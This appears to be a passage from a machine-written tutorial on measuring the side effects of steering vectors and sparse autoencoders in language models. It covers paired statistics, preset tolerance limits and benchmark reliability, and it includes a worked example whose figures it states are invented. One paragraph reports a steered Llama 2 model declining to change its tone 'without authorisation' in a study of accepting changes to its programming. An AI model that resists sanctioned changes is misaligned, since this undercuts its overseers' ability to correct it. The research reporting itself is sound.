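If two models had identical output distributions in every context, all the other claims would follow. But no test covers every context, and a small average difference is much weaker evidence than an exact match. Researchers therefore have to test the particular claim they care about, because evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for another.

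An SAE that improved a model's predictions shows how much the first two claims can differ. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE on activations from nine layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, they used gradients to find the layer that mattered most for predicting the next token, and replaced the activation there with the SAE's reconstruction. With 64 active features, the spliced model's loss on web text was 0.20 nats lower than the original's, so its perplexity was about 18% lower. Loss recovered was 1.03, whereas a perfect copy would score 1.

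The spliced model was nevertheless a poor copy of the original, with a KL divergence of 495, compared with 109 for a standard SAE at one layer. The paper does not state the unit, but if the figures are totals over 512-token passages, as its description of the training code suggests, they amount to about 0.97 and 0.21 nats per token. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to match the original model more closely, KL divergence fell to 98, and the loss rose from 0.20 nats below the original's to 0.07 nats above it.

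Zeng and colleagues checked whether the loss fell only because the method used the correct next token to choose the layer. When they used the model's own most probable token instead, the loss was still 0.21 nats below the original model's. They attribute the high KL divergence to sharper predictions and don't consider it a fault. That is reasonable for someone who wants a better predictor, but a researcher who wants the SAE's features to explain the original model should prefer the version with the higher loss, because it behaves more like that model.

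### Why the purpose decides

A developer who plans to deploy a modified model mainly needs evidence about task ability and named behaviours, measured on requests like those users will send. A large change in the output distribution can be harmless and is sometimes intended. Flips matter more if other software depends on the model's exact answers.

A spliced or simplified network that stands in for the original should match the original's output distribution, including its mistakes, on every kind of text the explanation is supposed to cover. Higher accuracy than the original's is a defect because it means the two networks' outputs differ.

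An ablation experiment relies on the contrast between the effect the hypothesis predicts and the effect on everything else, so the modified model doesn't have to be good at anything. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.30 nats on French and 0.01 on other languages, while ablating a random neuron raises both by 0.01. This supports the idea that the neuron is involved in French. If the loss had risen by 0.30 nats on every language, the same increase on French would have been weak evidence.

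### Setting the limit in advance

Researchers should decide how much loss of quality they will tolerate before they see the results. Otherwise, they can easily call whatever rise in perplexity they find negligible, whether it is 1% or 15%.

Raj's study is a good example to follow. Raj set limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on the loss of accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag. A steering strength was acceptable only if the lower confidence bound for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on all three tests. For each model, behaviour and direction of steering, Raj chose the acceptable strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, then tested the model at that strength on new questions.

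The effect on behaviour carried over almost exactly. The probability of the intended answer, out of two, rose by an average of 0.125 on the first questions and 0.124 on the new ones. Preservation was less reliable. Under the 1-point limit, 24 of the 56 combinations had a usable strength, but only nine of those 24 had both a real effect on behaviour and an acceptable loss of accuracy on the new questions. Of the combinations with a usable strength under the looser limits, 40 of 55 met both requirements at 3 points and 43 of 56 at 5 points.

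Someone who tries many intervention strengths and keeps the strongest one that passes will sometimes keep one that passed by luck, so the final test needs questions that weren't used to choose the strength. Raj also points out that the strict limit may reject harmless interventions, because the confidence bounds are wide compared with 1 point.

### Three comparisons

A researcher needs to compare the modified model with both the unmodified model and one whose activations have been changed by the same amount in a random direction. Without the second comparison, the researcher can't tell whether a side effect comes from the chosen direction or from disturbing the activations at all.

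"Equal size" can mean several things. Raj used random vectors of the same length, vectors computed from examples with randomly swapped labels, and random vectors scaled to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. All three had average effects near zero on the target behaviour, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors. Matching the KL divergence is the strictest comparison, because vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts. The same controls would also help explain side effects. If random vectors with the same KL divergence also reduced maths scores by 10 points, the loss would probably come from general disruption.

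The third comparison is with a prompt that asks for the same behaviour. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using SteerScope, a suite of 15 measures. They applied 23 methods, mostly activation steering, to two sizes of Gemma 2 and measured every side effect as a change from the unsteered model. No activation steering method both expressed the target concept more strongly than a good prompt and had side effects as small overall.

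One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, learns how strongly to steer at each token. It raised the larger model's score for expressing the concept by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average side effect of 0.12 on a normalised scale. A-PSR beats prompting on an older benchmark that covers only the concept, relevance and fluency, so the choice of which side effects to measure changed which method did better. The overall figure is an equally weighted average of 11 measures, so it can hide differences between them. Some steering methods did better than prompting on individual tests, and a developer who cares mostly about one ability might reasonably choose one of those methods instead.

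### Beyond the average

When researchers test an intervention on fixed text, they can at least report the distribution of changes in loss alongside the average. Useful details include the median change, the change that only one token in a thousand exceeds, and the passages with the largest increases. Researchers needed both the mean and the median to describe GPT-2 XL without layer normalization, because three passages produced nearly all of its extreme average loss. Token-level perplexity and LongPPL can help researchers focus on the tokens that matter.

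Zeng and colleagues used four measures of side effects when they strengthened or suppressed an SAE feature:

- the ratio of perplexity after the intervention to perplexity before it;
- the change in entropy, which is how spread out the next-token probabilities are;
- the cosine similarity between the final activations before and after;
- top-1 preservation, the share of positions where the most probable token stays the same.

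These four measures take little compute, and together they describe a change in predictions much better than perplexity does. But the published results are hard to use because they give only the factor by which each measure grew when the intervention strength doubled. The perplexity ratio grew 1.60-fold with ScopeSAE and 4.34-fold with a standard SAE. A rise from 1.1 to 1.76 and a rise from 5 to 8 are both 1.60-fold, although the first model might be usable and the second would not. The paper also treats growth in cosine similarity and top-1 preservation as damage, though higher values of both are better, so those figures may describe the shortfall from a perfect score. None of the four measures tests answers or named behaviours.

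### Generated text and related behaviours

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) proposed four standards for testing whether steering works. The test should use contexts similar to the intended use, account for the model's probabilities, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include a baseline. Tests of side effects should meet the same standards.

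Two of their examples show what goes wrong otherwise. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat to accept changes to its programming. When asked to speak more formally, the model agreed if the prompt offered options (A) and (B), but without the options it answered that it could not change its tone without authorisation. They also steered the model towards short-sighted choices. It wrote a far-sighted answer, which looked like a failure, but the opening words of the two opposite answers each had a probability of 0.39, so another random draw could easily have produced the short-sighted one.

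Their own method uses 50 open-ended prompts for each behaviour. Each prompt has two continuations written by GPT-4, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. Pres and colleagues compare the log-likelihood of each continuation before and after steering, concentrating on the cases where the original model's preference for the behaviour was weakest. They report the two groups of continuations separately. On the hardest quarter of the examples, the vector for short-sightedness lowered the (rescaled) log-likelihood of short-sighted continuations by 0.02 and that of far-sighted ones by 0.05. A single preference score would have shown that the preference moved in the intended direction, but not that both kinds of continuation became less likely.

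The method scores fixed continuations, so it still relies on teacher forcing and can't show what the steered model would write. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that text from GPT-4 may be a poor match for Llama's own. Raj's tests of generated answers suggest that this limitation matters. A judge model's ratings for flattery moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 in one direction and 2.77 in the other. For hallucination, the rating rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions, although the same vectors had worked on two-option questions. In 12 of 288 sets of answers, at least one answer had not ended after 4,096 tokens, which a multiple-choice test could not detect.

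Choosing which related behaviours to test takes some judgement. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steers each behaviour in a list and measures how all the others change as the strength increases, using prompts that give the affected behaviour an opportunity to appear. A behaviour is still worth testing when its steering vector is nearly at right angles to the chosen one. Across 1,176 combinations of model, layer and pair of behaviours, Raj found that the similarity between two vectors was weakly related to the direction of the side effect, with a rank correlation of 0.29. The strength of the similarity, ignoring its sign, was almost unrelated to the size of the side effect (0.04).

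Some prompts should also differ from those used to build the vector. Yang, Jiang and colleagues built vectors with English examples and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller Gemma model, the target effect usually survived, but 11 of 13 methods damaged the relevance of answers more than in English, and nine damaged fluency more.

### Paired differences

Both models can answer the same questions, so a researcher should analyse the change on each question instead of treating the two scores as separate samples. With $l$ and $g$ standing, as before, for the shares of answers lost and gained, the standard error of the change in accuracy over $n$ independent questions is approximately

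$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{g + l - (g-l)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After an intervention it loses 40 of those answers and gains 30 others, so accuracy falls by 1 point. The standard error is 0.84 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.6. If a researcher treated the two runs as independent samples, the interval would run from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 3.0. Pairing the results by question makes the estimate much more precise because most questions have the same result both times.

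The same approach works for loss. Tokens in one passage are related, so the researcher should average the change over each passage and treat the passages as the independent units.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The interval in this example includes zero, so the fall in accuracy is not statistically significant. That does not show that accuracy stayed the same, because the data are also compatible with a loss of 2.6 points. A small enough test will show no significant difference after almost any intervention.

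In Raj's maths results, for example, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points across 56 conditions. In 42 of them, the confidence interval for the change included zero, so most of the vectors would seem harmless if reported one at a time. Each steered model answered 64 problems. At that sample size, if a quarter of the answers flip, the interval extends about 12 points either side of the estimate, so a single test can easily miss a 10-point loss.

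To claim that an intervention preserves quality, a researcher should instead require the whole interval to lie within the limit chosen in advance. In the example with 1,000 questions, the interval ends at a loss of 2.6 points, so the result supports a claim that accuracy fell by less than 3 points, but not that it fell by less than 1.

Testing for a small loss of accuracy requires many questions. If an intervention flips 5% of answers but leaves true accuracy unchanged, a researcher needs about 3,900 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 1 percentage point. Raj's tests had between 1,172 and 1,500 questions each, which helps explain why so few vectors met the 1-point limit.

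### When nothing goes wrong

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if 1,000 prompts produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

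The prompts have to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 100 requests make 1,000 prompts, but if the rewordings of a request always succeed or fail together, the limit is 3%, not 0.3%. The rule also applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for requests that fail.

### One steering vector, step by step

Suppose a developer wants a chat model to flatter users less and has a steering vector for this. The model is for deployment, so the developer decides to make claims about task ability and two named behaviours. Before testing, the developer sets three limits:

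1. Accuracy on 4,000 exam questions, with written reasoning, may fall by less than 2 points.
2. When a user correctly points out a mistake, the model should still accept the correction. On 1,000 such prompts, the rate may fall by less than 3 points.
3. Among harmful requests that the original model refuses, the steered model may answer fewer than 0.5%. The developer tests 1,000, some of them in adversarial form.

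The developer uses perplexity on reference text as an early warning and will look for the cause if it rises by more than 5%. The random vector in the table causes the same KL divergence as the real vector. All the results are invented.

| Measurement | Original | Steering vector | Random vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 40% | 22% | 39% | 25% |
| Perplexity | 8.00 | 8.16 | 8.15 | – |
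| Exam questions correct | 70.0% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| Correct corrections accepted | 88% | 79% | 88% | 87% |
| Harmful requests newly answered | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vector reduces flattery and raises perplexity by only 2%. On the exam, the steered model lost 160 correct answers and gained 136. The confidence interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.2, which is within the limit. The steered model answered no harmful requests that the original model had refused, so the true rate of such answers is probably below 0.3%, which also passes.

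The vector fails on corrections. The steered model stopped accepting 120 of them and started accepting 30 others, a net loss with an interval of 6.7 to 11.3 percentage points. General disruption is not the cause, because the random vector had no such effect. With the prompt, the model stopped accepting 45 corrections and started accepting 35 others, and the interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 0.8. The prompt therefore passes, and it reduces flattery almost as much as the vector does. The developer should use the prompt, or try a weaker vector and test it on new questions.

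A researcher might study the same vector to find out whether its direction represents flattery. The result on corrections then helps test that hypothesis, because a direction that also makes the model reject valid corrections may represent disagreement in general. The exam score matters much less, provided the model still writes sensible answers.

### Whether the alternatives can be trusted

Replacing perplexity only helps if the new measurement works. Researchers have examined this most closely for SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight measures of SAE quality because they considered good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary but not sufficient. Their results seemed to confirm this, since Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of features, did slightly worse than others on the traditional measures but best on five of the eight.

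*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the benchmarks by repeating each measurement on the same SAE with different random seeds, checking whether scores improved as SAEs trained, and using artificial activations whose true features were known.

Two of the measures, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), did badly. SCR starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two properties, such as profession and gender. It removes the SAE features most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the confusion disappears. TPP removes the features linked to one category and checks whether only the classifier for that category gets worse.

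With ten features removed, TPP scores for the same SAE varied between seeds by 39% of their average. With 50 or more removed, TPP scores fell during training for all four SAEs in one experiment. On the artificial data, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect SAE containing the true features. With 500 features removed, the SAEs that had best recovered the true features tended to score lowest on SCR. Two of the five results that favoured Matryoshka SAEs came from SCR and TPP, so that evidence is weaker than it first seemed.

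Other measures were stable but missed an obvious fault. Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that each feature had another feature's direction, which makes the SAE useless for steering. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can identify a concept, scored the shuffled SAE 0.857 and the intact one 0.858. A larger version of the same test and a test of how well a language model can describe the features also missed the fault. All three tests measure only when a feature is active, not what it does. TPP and SCR did detect the shuffling, despite their other problems, and the rise in loss from splicing the SAE into the model almost certainly would too.

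Loss and KL divergence did well in the audit. Chanin compared how much each measure differed between four dissimilar SAEs with how much it fluctuated between successive saved copies during training. The ratio was 8.4 for loss and 10.4 for KL divergence. Two measures of how closely an SAE reconstructs the activations themselves had higher ratios, both 14.2. Among the measures that don't test reconstruction, the best had ratios of 5.4 to 6.6, and some were at about 1 or less. Chanin recommends that researchers keep reporting loss and KL divergence. However, a stable measure can still be insensitive to what a researcher cares about. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, SAEs with random features also kept the loss low.

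The audit is limited because most of its tests on real activations used one language model, and SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across versions of the artificial data. But its checks are simple enough to apply to any measurement of a steered or edited model. A researcher can run the test twice on the unmodified model to see how much the score varies by chance, then run it on a copy with known damage of the relevant kind. The damage could be looping text for a coherence judge, or fine-tuning to answer harmful requests for a safety test. If the damaged copy passes, a good score for the steered model is little evidence that it lacks that kind of damage.
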